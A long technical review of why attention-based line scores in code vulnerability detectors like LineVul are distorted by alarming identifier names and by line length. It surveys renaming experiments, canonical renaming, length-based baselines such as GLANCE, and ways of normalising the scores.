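To illustrate how their fuzzer's attention scores could go wrong, Wang and colleagues describe a harmless C function called `StackOverflow`, which opens the question-and-answer website of that name. A stack overflow is also a well-known kind of bug, and they say the function "might erroneously receive" high attention because its name resembles a source of vulnerabilities. They didn't test this by running a model on such a function and comparing its score with the one it would get under another name.

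If the name raises the score, it distorts the ranking as a matter of arithmetic, but most of the evidence on whether the name raises the score is indirect.

### How spelling affects first-layer attention

LineVul's scoring code uses the first layer, where a name can act only through its spelling and its position. The model looks up one learned vector for each token and another for the token's position, and adds them. Leaving out a rescaling step, the input for token j and its key are

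xⱼ = E(token j) + P(position j),  kⱼ = W xⱼ

where E and P are the two lookup tables and W is the key matrix. Nothing here depends on the surrounding code. At a given position, the pieces of `StackOverflow` have the same keys whether the function overflows a stack or opens a website. The other tokens still affect how much attention these pieces receive, because they supply the queries and compete in the softmax.

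A small change in a token's key can change the score of its whole line. In an input of 100 tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives every token a total of 1.0. If we replace one token with another whose scaled dot product with every query is higher by 1, the weight at that position in each row rises from 0.010 to e / (99 + e), or about 0.027. The new token receives a total of 2.67, and each of the other tokens drops to 0.98. A ten-token line with the new token scores 11.5 in this head, compared with 9.8 for a ten-token line without it. Splitting a long name into many tokens can raise the line's score further, but that increase comes from the name's length, not its meaning.

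Two stages of training could give an alarming name such a key. In pretraining, CodeBERT learned from both code and English documentation, and tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to acquire similar vectors. The piece `Overflow` in a function's name may therefore have a vector similar to that of `overflow` in a comment about a bug. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model to predict the "vulnerable" label. If a name occurs mostly in functions with that label, passing information about the name to the classifier can reduce the model's errors.

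A detector can rely on a name by giving it more attention, but it can also do so when the name has no attention peak in the first layer. A longer value vector would have a similar effect without any extra attention, and a later layer could also pick up the name.

### The case of `memcpy` and `strcpy`

The function `path_name` is a real case that fits this account. Its marked defect is a `strcpy` call. Pintore and colleagues found the highest first-layer scores on lines 1, 15, 17, 18 and 19, and they suspect that the detector had learned to associate the `memcpy` on line 18 with vulnerability. Their evidence is that `memcpy` occurs 766 times in Devign's 10,018 vulnerable functions, while `strcpy` appears in 36 of those functions.

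What the detector could learn from `memcpy` also depends on how often it appears in safe functions, and that count is missing. The 10,018 functions are about 80% of Devign's vulnerable functions, so they are presumably the training portion, which would also contain about 11,800 safe functions. The table shows what the detector could learn under three invented counts for the safe functions, assuming each of the 766 occurrences of `memcpy` is in a different vulnerable function.

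| Safe functions with `memcpy` | Share of `memcpy` functions that are vulnerable | What `memcpy` would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 72% | Vulnerability |
| 900 | 46% | Nothing, because 46% of all the functions are vulnerable |
| 1,500 | 34% | Safety |

`strcpy` could be a stronger sign of vulnerability than `memcpy` despite its low count. If only 5 safe functions contained `strcpy`, 88% of the functions with it would be vulnerable. A common word is not necessarily informative, although a model has fewer chances to learn a rare association.

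The counts also don't explain why line 1, the function's signature, scored high. Pintore and colleagues don't report how CodeBERT scores `path_name` before any fine-tuning. If line 18 already ranked high at that stage, Devign's labels could not be the cause.

*Broken Promises* (Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case, in which LineVul correctly labelled a function from the PHP engine as vulnerable. The function converts a value to a number without checking its type, but the highest-scoring line creates a small matrix unrelated to the bug. The tokens with the most attention on that line were `float`, `{{` and `}}`. In the training data, these tokens occur together 198 times in vulnerable functions and 67 times in other functions. Vulnerable functions therefore account for 75% of these occurrences, but only 7% of the functions in the dataset.

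This association is strong, although `float` is a built-in type, not a name a programmer chose. Its strength doesn't prove that it caused the peak. To show that, someone would have to remove the association from the training data, retrain the model and check whether the peak disappeared.

### What renaming does to small detectors

Renaming the identifiers in a program leaves its behaviour unchanged, so a detector that relies on what the program does should give the same answer. Imgrund and colleagues tested this with LineVul, CodeT5+ (a transformer with 220 million parameters) and three non-transformer detectors. ReVeal and CGIN process code as a graph, and StackLSTM processes it token by token.

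They trained the detectors on BigVul and altered the test functions in three main ways. In the first test, they reformatted the code in one of four common styles and kept all names. In the second, which they call uglification, they reformatted the code, removed the comments and replaced every variable name with twelve random letters. In the third, full obfuscation, they also renamed functions, inserted useless statements and rewrote numbers. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentages of vulnerable and safe functions that a detector identifies correctly, so guessing would score 50%.

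| Detector | Original | Reformatted | Uglified | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul | 93 | 58–59 | 50 | 52 |
| CodeT5+ | 95 | 59 | 51 | 54 |
| ReVeal | 64 | 63–64 | 62 | 51 |
| CGIN | 62 | 60–63 | 58 | 59 |
| StackLSTM | 63 | 63 | 61 | 51 |
| LineVul, trained on uniform layout | 84 | 68–69 | 56 | 57 |
| LineVul, trained on pre-tokenised code | 65 | 65 | 60 | 61 |

Most of LineVul's drop in score comes from layout. Reformatting alone lowered the score by 34 to 35 points, and removing the comments and variable names lowered it by another 7 to 9. That second drop may understate the effect of removing them, because LineVul's score was already close to chance. In the version of LineVul trained on a uniform layout, whose score was further above chance, the same step lowered it by 12 to 13 points. ReVeal lost only about one point.

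Even these 12 to 13 points don't measure the effect of names alone, because the step also removed comments, which Al Debeyan and colleagues had found to influence LineVul. The random twelve-letter names probably also split into more tokens than ordinary variable names, so more of each function would fall beyond the 512-token limit. The test left function names unchanged, so it doesn't cover a case like `StackOverflow`. Full obfuscation renamed functions, but it also changed much else.

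Imgrund and colleagues also averaged each detector's accuracy over all the versions of the code, giving more weight to versions that a language model scored as more natural. LineVul's average was 59%, which is 37% below its original accuracy. Their abstract reports losses of up to 30%, which is less than their table shows.

Renaming doesn't always make models worse. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) tested simple models based on code metrics and token counts, using the projects FFmpeg and QEMU. Renaming the test functions made the models worse when the training and test functions came from the same mixture of projects, but slightly better when the models were trained on FFmpeg and tested on QEMU. The paper suggests that project-specific names are misleading in a new project. However, a model that used only code metrics also got worse in the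 same-mixture test, falling from 0.64 to 0.55 on a measure of ranking quality, so the renaming must have changed something besides vocabulary, perhaps measures of length.

### What renaming does to large language models

Renaming can also change the answers of large models. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) found that changing function or variable names, or adding library functions, could produce wrong answers from PaLM2 in 26% of cases and from GPT-4 in 17%. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most models it tested got worse at finding vulnerabilities after the researchers renamed variables, methods and classes.

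*Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases* (2025) reports the experiment closest to the `StackOverflow` example. It tested a UniXcoder detector trained on BigVul and six large models from 2024 and 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers gave safe C and C++ functions a name that labelled them vulnerable, and unsafe ones a name that labelled them non-vulnerable. (Their table of sample sizes swaps the two groups, probably by mistake.) Both changes misled the models, usually towards the verdict in the name. Giving pointers and arrays alarming names generally had no effect.

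A name that states the answer is much more obvious than `StackOverflow`, which only hints at it. The experiment also didn't give any functions neutral names, so part of the effect may come from losing the original name. But that can't easily explain why the errors usually went in the direction the new name suggested.

An alarming name can also lead a model to check code more closely. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on programs with wrong names, such as `attraction` for a repulsive force. In readable code, the model detected the error from the signs in the formulas. In obfuscated code, it kept the wrong names in its cleaned-up version, but it corrected names that suggested malware, such as `exfil_range`, by working out what the algorithm did.

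Names affect accuracy even on questions about what a program outputs, which are unrelated to security. In *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, renaming reduced accuracy more than adding dead code, flattening the control flow or making calls indirect, the three other kinds of obfuscation tested. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found that removing names lowered the accuracy of nearly all models by at least ten percentage points or per cent, and by over 20% to 30% in several settings.

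Part of the reason may be that familiar names lead models to recall memorised solutions. *When Names Disappear* changed the inputs of known problems and found that models sometimes still gave the old answer instead of the new one. Obfuscating the names made this much less common, and in many cases stopped it entirely.

### Does renaming change the attention scores?

All these experiments measured predictions. No published study seems to measure how much attention an identifier in source code receives before and after renaming, though three come close.

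Imgrund and colleagues ranked lines by first-layer attention, but only in the original and reformatted code, because marked lines become harder to match to their altered versions as the code changes more. LineVul ranked a marked line first in 40% of the original functions and in 36% to 39% of the reformatted ones. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that a random ranking would do so in 26% to 29%. The same reformatting had reduced LineVul's balanced accuracy from 93% to below 60%, so a detector's predictions can become much less accurate while its attention ranking changes little.

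Their results also cast doubt on the idea that fine-tuning ties first-layer attention to the labels. They trained three versions of CodeT5+, one each on original, uniformly formatted and pre-tokenised code, and all three ranked a marked line first in exactly 38.67% of the original functions. LineVul's three versions were within two percentage points of each other. Fine-tuning may therefore do little to the first layer, and the peak on `memcpy` could come from pretraining. But the three training sets contained the same names with the same labels, so the models could instead have learned the same associations from each.

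*Post-Hoc Attention Steering* compared attention in original and obfuscated programs, with renaming as one kind of obfuscation. When Qwen2.5-Coder-7B answered correctly, its late layers attended more to the code, relative to the instructions, in obfuscated programs than in the originals. The measure adds up the attention to all code tokens, so it can't show whether names gained or lost attention.

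Khan, P and Shaik (2026) report the most informative experiment in *Deneb-Vritra*, though it didn't use source code. They studied Laya, an encoder with 421 million parameters that answers questions about a text by choosing among options. Each option has a short name and a description, such as "billing" and a sentence about invoices. They moved each name to another option's description and checked whether the model followed the name or the description. A fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with the correct name in 59% of cases and the one with the correct description in 33%.

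Much of the names' influence came through attention. Khan and colleagues blocked attention from each option's marker (the token from which the model reads that option's score) to the option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28. In a sample of 320 questions, this reduced the share of choices that followed the name from 67% to 16%. Accuracy with the original names stayed at 90%.

The amount of attention tracked this influence across layers but not across individual heads. When attention was averaged over the heads in each layer, its rank correlation with the layer's influence was 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Across individual heads, the correlation was 0.01. Khan and colleagues had expected the model to read the names in the first third of its layers, but it did so in the middle layers. If code detectors work in a similar way, LineVul's first-layer scores could miss a name that determined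 the verdict.

### What names contribute

Attention to a name can be justified, because names often carry information that the rest of a function lacks. For example, if `copy` expects a length in bytes, a reader can suspect a bug in the call `copy(dst, src, len_words)` from the name `len_words` alone. After renaming, the call might be `f1(v1, v2, v3)`, which contains no sign of a unit mismatch.

Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own test. Programmers usually choose variable names deliberately, so renaming variables removes information that may be essential for finding a vulnerability. People use this information too. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) cites research that describes identifiers as "beacons" for programmers trying to understand code. Since names are informative, it makes sense that CodeBERT gave method names the most attention per token when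 Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues trained it to write documentation.

A model may therefore lose accuracy after renaming either because it relied on a misleading shortcut or because it lost useful evidence. Replacing a name with a misleading one distinguishes these cases better than removing it, because a model that also uses the rest of the code may detect the conflict.

Models can recover some of the missing information from context. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) tested whether a variable's role, such as stepping through a loop, can be read from a language model's internal vectors. Neutral renaming lowered the score by only 0.006 to 0.017, to about 0.88, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The renaming left the other names and the comments in place, so the model still had plenty of clues. First-layer attention can't use such clues, because it is computed before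 the model has combined information from different tokens.

### Canonical renaming as a remedy

One proposed remedy is to replace every name with a standard placeholder before the code goes into the model. The first function becomes `FUN1`, the first variable `VAR1`, and so on, and each name keeps its placeholder throughout. `StackOverflow` and `parse_header` would then look alike, so neither could attract attention by its meaning.

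In *Broken Promises*, Imgrund and colleagues tried several remedies on transformers. "Normalising" the training code, or rewriting it in a canonical form, worked best, raising LineVul's weighted average accuracy from 59% to 67%. On a separate dataset from Chromium and Debian, it raised accuracy from 50% to 64%, compared with 55% for pre-tokenised code, which a parser had split into tokens separated by spaces. But the canonical form standardised only the layout, so these gains are not evidence that changing the names helps. The researchers kept the variable names so that they could measure their effect.

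Khan and colleagues' results suggest that training with neutral names is not enough if the real names return later. They trained versions of Laya with extra copies of some questions in which the option names were altered. When the altered names were letters, numbers or random strings, the model still followed the name in 52% of the swapped test questions. When the copies instead paired real names with the wrong descriptions, the model learned to rely on the descriptions, and the share fell to 7%. A code detector might also need either canonical names in both training and use, or training examples with misleading names.

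Canonical renaming also has limits that no training can remove. It can't replace `memcpy` or `strcpy` without hiding what those calls do, so it would not fix the peak in `path_name`. It discards the useful information in names like `len_words`. And the placeholders are spelled differently from each other, so `VAR1` and `VAR17` could still receive different amounts of first-layer attention.

### An experiment that would settle the question

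To test the `StackOverflow` example, a researcher could pair each defective function with a repaired version and give the model both versions, once with an alarming name and once with a neutral one. The names should split into the same number of tokens and be about equally common, so that neither length nor rarity can explain a difference in attention. In C, a function's name comes before its body, so repairing the body wouldn't change the name's position.

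The table shows one possible result. Its figures are invented and give the average attention that each token of the name receives across LineVul's twelve heads. The average for all tokens is always 12.

| Code | Neutral name | Alarming name | Effect of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 12 | 20 | +8 |
| Defective | 13 | 21 | +8 |
| **Effect of the defect** | **+1** | **+1** | |

Here the name adds 8 whether or not the code is defective, so the peak is spurious. If it added 8 only in defective code, the model would be combining the name with its context. The first layer could hardly produce that result, because the name's keys and most of the queries are the same in both twins. The experiment should therefore also measure later layers.

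The researcher should also record the rank of the defective line and the predicted probability. If an alarming name raised the attention score but not the probability, a programmer could wrongly conclude that the name had influenced the prediction. If it raised only the probability, the programmer could not tell from the scores that the detector relied on the name. Running the same functions through CodeBERT before fine-tuning would show whether any peak in attention came from training on the vulnerability labels or was already there.

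## Why do long lines receive high attention scores?

Most tools score a line by adding up the attention its tokens receive, so a line can score high just by having many tokens. Unlike an alarming name, a long line can distort a ranking even if none of its tokens receives extra attention.

### Adding up tokens

In the earlier example with four tokens, `free` received 1.6 and `(`, `buf` and `)` received 0.8 each. Suppose a programmer puts `free` on one line and the other three tokens on the next. The first line scores 1.6 and the second scores 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8, or 2.4. The second line ranks higher, although each of its tokens received half as much attention as `free`.

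If a model has H heads and every token spreads its attention evenly, each token receives 1 from each head. A line with m tokens then has

line score = H × m

LineVul has 12 heads, so a line with 40 tokens would score 480 and a line with 8 tokens would score 96.

In practice, attention varies between tokens, so a line's score is its number of tokens multiplied by their average score. If the tokens on the 40-token line have the usual average of 12, those on the 8-token line need an average above 60 for their line to score higher.

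In the DietCode measurements, average attention per token differs between kinds of statement by at most a factor of 1.8. Individual lines vary more than these averages, because a single token can receive many times the usual amount. But line lengths easily differ by a factor of ten, as between a closing brace and a call with several arguments, so length probably determines which line scores higher in many comparisons.

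These totals assume that the function fills the whole input. LineVul pads shorter functions to 512 tokens, and its scoring code seems to count attention from the padding to the real tokens. Under even attention, an 8-token line in a 128-token function would then score 384 instead of 96, and three quarters of that score would come from padding. The 40-token line would still score five times as much as the 8-token line.

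### Row sums measure only length

If a tool mistakenly summed the rows of the attention matrix instead of the columns, a line's score would depend only on its number of tokens. In a model with 12 heads, every token would score 12, so a line of m tokens would score exactly 12m. The mistake could be hard to notice because a ranking by length can look reasonable.

The formula with row sums that Pintore and colleagues printed would give longer lines higher scores, but one of their examples confirms that they didn't calculate their scores that way. In `arm_dma_alloc`, a function from the Linux kernel, CodeBERT's first-layer score was highest on line 8, which contains only `return memory;` and is too short to have ranked first by row sums.

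The same example shows that the longest line doesn't always receive the highest score. Line 7 has about 14 words and symbols and line 8 has only 3, so for line 8 to score higher, its tokens must have received well over four times as much attention on average. The attention on line 8 didn't help to find the defect, which is on line 4, and the detector also failed to label the function as vulnerable.

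Line length matches the attention scores better in `path_name`, which comes from the version-control program Git. The table counts each word, number and symbol as one token, although CodeBERT would split some of the names further.

| Line | Content | Tokens | Among the high-scoring lines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Function signature | 15 | Yes |
| 8 | First `for` loop | 15 | No |
| 13 | Pointer arithmetic | 12 | No |
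| 14 | `strcpy` call, the marked defect | 7 | No |
| 15 | Second `for` loop | 15 | Yes |
| 17 | Pointer arithmetic | 8 | Yes |
| 18 | `memcpy` call | 13 | Yes |
| 19 | Assignment to an array element | 9 | Yes |

All five high-scoring lines are longer than the marked one, so the `memcpy` line may have outscored the `strcpy` line partly because it has almost twice as many tokens. But length can't be the whole explanation, because lines 8 and 15 contain the same text and only line 15 is among the high-scoring lines.

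Replacing this function's attention scores with token counts gives the same Detection Alignment, 0.042. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the function has 22 lines of code and any score that rates the marked line as about average would give a similar alignment.

### What makes a line long for the model?

A line's token count can differ greatly from the number of words a programmer sees. The function name `unPremulSkImageToPremul`, which Fu and Tantithamthavorn use as an example, becomes eight tokens. If every token receives equal attention, the name adds 96 to the line's score, as much as a whole line of eight common words and symbols. A common name that stays a single token adds 12.

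Names specific to one project tend to be split into more tokens than common words, so a rare name can raise a line's score even if the model has learned nothing about that name.

A split name doesn't always decide the ranking. In Fu and Tantithamthavorn's example, the defect is a variable with the wrong type on the ninth line, and they report that LineVul identified this line despite the long name in the function's signature. But they chose the example to illustrate their tool, so it can't show how often this happens.

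Indentation can also add tokens. CodeBERT uses the vocabulary of RoBERTa, an English model, and generally turns each extra space before a word into a separate token. A statement inside several nested blocks can therefore score higher than the same statement unindented. Tabs may have a different effect, because scoring code based on LineVul's release converts tab markers to newline markers before it splits the tokens into lines.

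Line breaks affect a line's score because they determine which tokens a tool adds together. In `arm_dma_alloc`, the final call continues onto a second line, so its tokens are split between two line scores. If every token received equal attention, a 40-token statement would score 480 on one line but only 240 on each of two equal lines, even though the program would do the same thing.

When Imgrund and colleagues reformatted code, LineVul ranked a marked line first about as often as before. But the formatting styles they used may have left most long lines long, so length could still have a strong effect.

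### The 512-token cutoff

Long lines also use up CodeBERT's limit of 510 code tokens sooner. The limit fits 51 lines averaging 10 tokens, but only 34 lines averaging 15. A line that crosses the cutoff gets a score only for its first part. Extra length therefore helps a line near the start of a function rank higher, but it can push lines near the end out of the ranking.

The cutoff also affects LineVul's prediction for the whole function. Al Debeyan and colleagues examined the 118 vulnerable test functions that LineVul missed and concluded that truncation was the main cause of the errors. They replaced CodeBERT with LongCoder, which accepts up to 4,096 tokens, but limited memory restricted them to 1,024. Recall, the share of vulnerable functions detected, rose from 88% to 93%, and the F1 score rose from 0.92 to 0.94.

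The longer input did not change the F1 score on the version of BigVul without comments and other suspected sources of bias. Both models scored 0.96. Removing comments also shortens functions, so fewer may have needed the extra space. Al Debeyan and colleagues report only predictions for whole functions in this experiment, so it is unknown whether LongCoder ranked lines better.

LineVul can classify a function correctly even when its input is truncated. Of the 1,055 vulnerable test functions, 426 were too long for CodeBERT, but LineVul missed only 118 functions in total, so it must have correctly classified at least 308 of the truncated ones. Some of these had a marked line before the cutoff. If all of a function's marked lines came after the cutoff, LineVul classified it correctly without the defect in its input and could rank only unmarked lines.

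### How well does length predict defects?

Ranking lines by length might still be useful if long lines contain more defects. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a simple method called GLANCE on this idea in *Code-line-level Bugginess Identification*. They first compared buggy lines with clean ones in the defective files from one release of ActiveMQ, a Java messaging program.

| Average per file | Buggy lines | Clean lines |
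|---|---|---|
| Tokens per line | 5.09 | 3.29 |
| Function calls per line | 1.21 | 0.37 |
| Share with a control keyword, such as `if`, `for` or `return` | 23.8% | 13.8% |

The token counts are low because GLANCE counts roughly the words on a line, not the pieces a transformer reads. On average, 8.2% of lines with at least three tokens were buggy, as were 8.8% of lines with a control keyword and 14% of lines with at least one function call. The figures for control keywords imply that about 5% of all lines in these files were buggy, so length alone modestly predicted bugs, and function calls predicted them better.

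GLANCE first selects files that are likely to contain defects. One version simply takes the largest half of the files, while another uses a classifier trained on the words in each file. For every line in a selected file, GLANCE then calculates

score = number of tokens × (number of function calls + 1)

It ranks the lines by this score, moves all lines with a control keyword to the front, and flags the top half as buggy. Lines with equal scores stay in their original order.

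GLANCE would produce the following ranking for the function `greet`, which copies a string into an array that may be too small. The counts include words and numbers but not punctuation.

| Rank | Line | Tokens | Calls | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4: `if (n > 0) {` | 3 | 0 | 3, moved to the front |
| 2 | 3: `int n = strlen(name);` | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 5: `strcpy(buf, name);` | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 1: `void greet(char *name) {` | 4 | 0 | 4 |
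| 5 | 7: `puts("done");` | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 2: `char buf[8];` | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Line 4, which compares `n` with the wrong number, ranks first, and line 5, which overflows the array, ranks third. The closing braces on lines 6 and 8 score zero and rank last. A programmer could find this ranking helpful, although the method has no information about strings, arrays or overflows. Line 4 would also rank first if its condition were correct.

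Guo and colleagues compared GLANCE with existing methods on 142 releases of 19 Java projects. The existing methods included the static analysis tools PMD and CheckStyle, which search for predefined patterns, and language models that treat unusual code as suspicious. They also included LineDP, which uses LIME to find the 20 words that contribute most to the prediction that a file is defective. GLANCE performed as well as or better than the existing methods on eight measures, but it produced many false alarms.

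Like LineVul, LineDP learns from labels on larger pieces of code and then ranks lines using an explanation of the model. It scores a line by the number of risky words on it, so it also favors long lines. GLANCE matched this kind of method without explaining a model, so good line rankings alone are not evidence that a detector has learned what makes code defective. However, the test covered general bugs in Java files, and length may predict security vulnerabilities in C functions less well.

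Simple measurements such as size may also contain information that newer models miss. Adding hand-crafted features to eight recent deep-learning models that rank lines significantly improved their predictions on releases of nine software projects, though the benefit could come from features other than length.

### Are long lines more dangerous, or just longer?

A line with ten words has twice as many places for an error as a line with five. Long lines would therefore contain more defects even if every word in a program were equally likely to be wrong. In that case, the average length of a defective line would be

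average for defective lines = μ + σ² / μ

where μ is the average length of all lines and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the lengths vary. In the ActiveMQ files, μ was close to 3.29, the average for clean lines. The average of 5.09 for buggy lines would follow if σ were about 2.4 words, which is quite plausible. Guo and colleagues' figures for length may therefore reflect only the number of places where something can go wrong.

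Line length explains their figures for function calls less well. Clean lines had about 0.11 calls per word and buggy lines about 0.24, so buggy lines contained more calls relative to their length. A tool that takes calls into account can therefore use information that a token count would miss.

Datasets that mark every edited line may increase the advantage of long lines. If a fix also renames a variable or changes an argument elsewhere, a long line is more likely than a short one to contain the edited word.

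Measures that count lines also understate the effort of reading long ones. Suppose a file has 20 lines with 20 tokens each and 80 lines with 5 tokens each, and every token is equally likely to be defective. The long lines contain 400 of the 800 tokens, so a reader who inspects them finds half of the defects in 20% of the lines, but has to read half of the code. Effort@20%Recall, one of the measures that Fu and Tantithamthavorn used, counts lines, so it would show a large reduction in effort.

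### Length as a shortcut for whole functions

Length alone can often distinguish a vulnerable function from its repaired version. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) reports that the repaired version was longer in 87.5% of its pairs, because most fixes add code. A rule that always calls the shorter version vulnerable is therefore right for 87.5% of those pairs.

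Buggy lines tend to be longer than clean lines, but vulnerable functions tend to be shorter than their repaired versions, so neither relation is a general rule about vulnerabilities. A model that had learned to treat longer code as more dangerous would do well at picking out buggy lines but badly at telling vulnerable functions from repaired ones.

The study checked whether length could explain the results of two other methods. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal vectors. The researchers tested it on 67 models. The other method was tf-idf, which represents a text by its words and gives more weight to rare ones. The table gives their scores; guessing would score about 0.5.

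| Group of pairs | Number of pairs | Probe | tf-idf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths differ by less than 5% | 564 | 0.72–0.83 | 0.64 |
| Lengths differ by 5% to 20% | 319 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.85 |
| Lengths differ by more than 20% | 117 | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| Vulnerable version is the longer one | 125 | 0.41–0.64 | 0.45 |

The last group overlaps with the other three. The study concludes that the probe uses content that length doesn't explain, because the probe clearly beat tf-idf on pairs of similar length. But the two versions in these pairs still differ in length, by less than 5%. Even if all 125 pairs with a longer vulnerable version were in the first group, the length rule would be right for the other 439 of that group's 564 pairs, or 78%, which equals the probe's median score there.

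The probe may be unable to detect such small differences in length, so its score could still come from content. The 125 reversed pairs are a harder test because a method that relies on length should get them wrong. The probe's median on these pairs was 0.55, close to guessing. According to the study, the probe also depends on code added by a fix and doesn't work for fixes that remove code.

### Separating attention from length

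There seems to be no published measurement of the correlation between attention-based line scores and line length in a code model. A researcher could easily make one by ranking the lines of each function by attention and by number of tokens, then calculating how closely the two rankings agree.

Adding up token scores almost guarantees that longer lines will tend to score higher. A strong correlation between length and attention wouldn't show that attention is useless, because the differences between the two rankings might still contain information about defects. It is more important to compare how well each ranking finds the marked lines.

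LineVul's published results don't show whether attention ranks lines better than token count does. In Imgrund and colleagues' test, attention put a marked line first in 40% of functions, compared with an estimated 26% to 29% for a random ranking. If ranking by token count also reached 40%, attention would have no practical advantage on this measure. If it reached only 30%, attention scores would reflect something besides token count, though that might be a risky function call or a familiar layout rather than the defect itself.

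A researcher could also pair each marked line with an unmarked line from the same function that has the same number of tokens, and record which has the higher attention score. If attention depended only on length, the marked line would score higher in about half the pairs. The paired lines should also have similar positions and numbers of function calls, because a signature always comes first and calls are more common on buggy lines.

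Dividing each line's score by its number of tokens would also remove the direct advantage of long lines, but a line with one high-scoring token could then rank first merely because it is short. Comparing lines of equal length avoids this problem because a sum and an average rank them in the same order.

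## Can the scores be corrected by normalising or contextualising tokens?

An alarming name raises the scores of a few tokens, while a long line can score high because its total includes many ordinary tokens, so a correction for one problem may not fix the other. Several corrections change only how line scores are calculated from the trained model's internal numbers. Researchers have tested few of them on defects.

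### Correcting for length

LineVul adds up the scores of the m tokens on a line to get a total, S. A tool could instead use one of these measures:

- the mean, S / m
- the maximum, which is the highest token score on the line
- the top-k mean, which is the average of the k highest token scores
- the residual, S − (a + bm), where a and b describe the straight line that best predicts S from m over many lines of code

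In this invented example, a is 0 and b is 12, LineVul's average score per token.

| Line | Tokens | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Top-3 mean | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `}` | 1 | 15 | 15.0 | 15 | 15 | +3 |
| `strcpy(buf, name);` | 7 | 100 | 14.3 | 34 | 22 | +16 |
| A harmless logging call | 30 | 330 | 11.0 | 20 | 18 | −30 |

The sum puts the logging call first because it has the most tokens. The mean puts the closing brace first, although the brace scores only slightly above average and the `strcpy` line contains a token that scores 34. A brace could easily rank first in practice, since Zhang and colleagues observed in their DietCode work that CodeBERT gives noticeable attention to braces and semicolons. The other three measures put the `strcpy` line first.

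The maximum and the top-k mean reduce the effect of length, but they make the ranking depend on very few tokens. If one name in the logging call scored 40 instead of 20, the call would rank first on both. Longer lines also have more chances to contain a high score. If token scores followed a normal distribution, the highest of 8 would average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 40 about 2.2.

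The residual removes the average advantage of long lines but not their greater variation. If token scores vary independently, the variation in their sum grows with √m, where m is the number of tokens in the line, so the residual of a 40-token line varies 2.2 times as much as that of an 8-token line. Long lines would then be overrepresented at both ends of the ranking. The mean has the opposite problem, because it varies most on lines with a single token. Dividing the residual by √m would put all lines on the same scale only if the scores were independent. Neighbouring tokens probably have related scores, so a tool would have to measure the variation at each length.

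Long names need a separate correction. *Naturalness of Attention* (Saad and Sharma, 2023) averaged the scores of each word's pieces before analysing CodeBERT's attention. If a tool did this before adding up a line, and every token had the average score of 12, the eight-piece name `unPremulSkImageToPremul` would add 12 to the total instead of 96. An alarming name would still score high, because averaging only corrects for the number of pieces.

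Zhang and colleagues recognised that a plain mean can favour statements made up of unimportant tokens, so DietCode uses a weighted mean. The weights come from a softmax over each token's average attention in the whole dataset. By their formula, the weights for Java tokens differ by at most 3%, because average attention ranges only from 0.00005 for `coverage` to 0.029 for `boolean`. The result is therefore almost a plain mean, unless their code rescales the attention values first.

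There seems to be no published comparison of these measures on marked defective lines.

### How noise builds up in sums

Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, analysed how noise builds up in sums and maxima. Their tool looks for insecure statements in generated code without using attention. It shows a finished program to a language model twice, once with an instruction to review its security and once with an instruction to review its style. For each token, it then compares how likely the model is to copy that token under the two instructions:

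dₜ = log p(token t | style review) − log p(token t | security review)

A positive value, called audit pressure, means that the model is less likely to keep the token when it reviews the code for security. The tool sets negative values to zero and adds up the rest within each statement.

Because the tool discards negative values, random errors no longer cancel. Suppose a program is secure and every dₜ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The expected total for n tokens is σn/√(2π), or about 0.4σ per token. A secure program with 800 tokens then scores about 319σ, and one with 400 tokens scores about 160σ.

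The highest statement score grows much more slowly. If a program has R statements with at most m tokens each, the expected maximum is no more than

σm/√(2π) + σ√(2m log R)

With m = 10, doubling the program from 40 statements to 80 raises this limit only from 12.6σ to 13.4σ. Rahman and colleagues therefore compare programs by their highest statement score.

Within a program, however, they rank statements by a sum, so the same argument counts against their ranking. Noise alone would give a 40-token statement an average score of 16σ and an 8-token statement 3.2σ. Attention weights are also never negative, so their sum grows with the number of tokens too.

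### Weighting attention by the value vectors

A large attention weight has little effect if it multiplies a short value vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed replacing the weight aᵢⱼ with

aᵢⱼ × ‖f(xⱼ)‖, where f(x) = (xWⱽ + bⱽ)Wᴼ

Here xⱼ is the vector of token j as it enters the layer. Wⱽ and bⱽ turn it into a value vector, and Wᴼ is the head's output matrix. This measure ignores the direction of the vector, unlike the contribution measure of Cunningham and Muça Cirone.

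The correction mostly affects markers and punctuation. In BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and vector length for the separator marker, so large weights tended to fall on short vectors. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for other tokens. They also used a translation model to match English words to their German counterparts, and checked the matches against human annotations. In the best layer, the error rate was 30% with plain weights and 25% with the correction.

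This correction would do little about long lines, because the vector lengths in BERT typically varied by only about 22% around their average, far less than line lengths do. It could also make the problem with names worse. In BERT, rarer words tended to have longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75. If CodeBERT behaves the same way, the pieces of an unusual name would score higher relative to keywords and punctuation.

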